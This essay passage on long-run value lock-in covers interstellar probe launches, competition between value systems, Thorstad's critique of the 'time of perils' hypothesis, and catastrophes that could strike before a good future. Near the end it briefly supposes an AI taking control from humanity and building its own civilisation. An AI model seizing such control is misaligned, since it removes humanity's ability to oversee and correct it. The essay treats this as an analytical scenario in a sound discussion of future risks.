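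Waiting is also risky. Suppose people need 300 years of reflection, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that some group permanently imposes a bad social order. They would have a 22% chance of finishing. If AI shortened the reflection to 85 years, the chance would be 65%. For a 90% chance of completing all 300 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.035%. So people would need a fairly stable society long before they knew what a good one looked like, without also making their current moral opinions permanent.

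### Ships that nobody could overtake

Settling space could make early decisions permanent even if nobody tried to enforce them. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), argue that a civilisation already spread among the stars could fairly easily send probes to every reachable galaxy, and that humanity could probably do so too. Each probe would build copies of itself when it arrived. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, because rockets waste most of their energy pushing their own fuel, and extra probes would make up for those destroyed by dust on the way.

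*Eternity in Six Hours* calculates that the launches would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours, or roughly 14 billion years of human energy use at today's rate. If the launches were spread over ten years, they would need only about one 15,000th of the Sun's output. Industry could supply this after about 30 doublings, instead of the 44 needed to use all of the Sun's energy. With yearly doublings, the launches could begin about thirty years after industry started to run itself. An online summary, *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours?*, adds that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which would require seven to ten fewer doublings.

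The summary gives the number of galaxies reachable at each of three speeds. The travel times in the table follow from those speeds and exclude the time needed to speed up and slow down.

| Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | To the nearest star | 100,000 light years, the width of the Milky Way | To the Andromeda galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 8.5 years | 200,000 years | 5 million years |
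| 80% | 762 million | 5.3 years | 125,000 years | 3.1 million years |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 4.3 years | 101,000 years | 2.5 million years |

Hardly any space settlement would happen within a hundred years, but the launches could already decide who gets what. If a ship leaves at 99% of the speed of light and people change their minds 50 years later, a radio message telling it to stop takes 4,950 years to catch up. A rival ship sent at the same time as the message, at 99.9% of the speed of light, takes 5,500 years. A slow first launch is much easier to undo. If the first ship travels at half the speed of light, a rival that leaves 50 years later at 99% overtakes it in about 51 years.

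Being first isn't always enough. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that when two groups from the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. A group can also do well by settling nearby space slowly at first and using the resources it gains there for faster, longer journeys. Power on Earth and in the solar system when the launches happen might therefore determine who owns distant galaxies.

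The first owners of star systems might keep them forever, since MacAskill thinks the systems could turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, a "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners could trade later, but only from that initial distribution. The claim about defence is a guess. Castles also favoured defenders until attackers developed better weapons, though MacAskill points out that new weapons would stop appearing once society had invented everything it could.

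Early ownership also wouldn't have to settle how people use the galaxies. MacAskill suggests that arriving probes could build radio telescopes and wait for further instructions. People at home could spend the 2.5 million years of a journey to Andromeda deciding what to do there. A probe would have at least an even chance of staying loyal for the whole trip only if its yearly chance of drifting were below about 3 in ten million.

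All of this assumes that current physics and cosmology are right. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that self-copying probes are feasible but calls such far-future scenarios "extremely speculative".

### What could still change it

Competition could replace good values even if nobody abandons them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change. Or many groups could compete until the values that spread best became the most common, which might produce a stable result that nobody chose.

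Over long periods, a group that grows slightly faster than the rest can come to control most of the economy. Suppose a group with 1% of all resources cares only about growth, and its resources grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. It overtakes the rest in about 4,600 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AIs with very different final goals might be equally good at gathering resources. Even with equal skill, though, a society that spends its wealth on good lives has less to invest than one that spends everything on growth. To avoid being overtaken, it would need rules that stop growth-focused groups from expanding, and someone powerful enough to enforce them.

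Internal conflict is another threat. Copies of Stalin might make poor allies, because each would want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem with copies of human minds in general, since each copy might pursue its own happiness. They expect newly designed AIs to be easier to unite around a common goal. But if several people or countries share control of those AIs, the controllers could still come into conflict over the goal.

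Some shocks would hit every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security, because a society that depends on a single system might be open to attacks that couldn't spread through a more divided world. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than ours, though the models they cite suggest we probably won't meet one for billions of years. They are cautious about predicting a trillion years of physics from a few centuries of science. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

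*On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but doubts that concern for the distant future would be among them, because people favour themselves and those close to them, and because causing harm is easier than doing good. If that's right, the methods for making a society last are more likely to preserve a selfish society than a near-optimal one.

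### Would the danger pass?

Thorstad questions whether humanity will ever be safe enough for a good state to last. His 2023 article *High risk, low reward* examines the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Many people who worry about existential risk rely on this hypothesis. At a constant risk of 20% per century, which Thorstad uses as an example, humanity could expect to survive only about four more full centuries. A 50% chance of lasting a million years would require a risk of about 0.007% per century, nearly 2,900 times lower.

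Thorstad finds no convincing reason to expect such a large fall in risk. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting under a world government. But that government would answer to only about six times as many people as India or China does now. Thorstad argues that it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as a country with 5% of the world's people, since it would answer to twenty times as many.

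In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety, until the risk of catastrophe falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

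Spreading to other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth could probably conquer a colony on Mars without much trouble. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to build. If existential risk were 20% per century, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

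In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger by giving control to a single power able to manage the risks. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument, so his objections don't refute theirs. But if he is right about wisdom, wealth and space, lasting safety may require concentrated control that could also make a bad society permanent. AI-enforced treaties might avoid this by guarding against a few dangers and leaving everything else open, if countries could agree on them in time.

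### Catastrophes before a good state

An AI takeover, a war or a seizure of power could end society's progress before it reached a state worth preserving. An AI that took control from humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which might be very stable. This outcome would be a nearly total loss on moral views that value only what happens to humans, but on other views its value would depend on what the AI's civilisation was like.

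If a war or an engineered disease killed everyone, intelligent life might still return. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If no other mammals survived, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Either outcome could take hundreds of millions of years.

A seizure of power could happen during take-off. If AI capabilities double every three months, a country six months ahead has AI four times as capable as its rival's. If they double every two weeks, the same lead makes its AI about 8,000 times as capable. The winner could still choose to share power later, so a near-best future would remain possible, but it would depend on that choice.

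A smaller disaster could also prevent society from reaching a near-best state within a hundred years. Thorstad cites Derek Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of people, after which recovery takes centuries. The survivors' descendants might still build a near-best society eventually.
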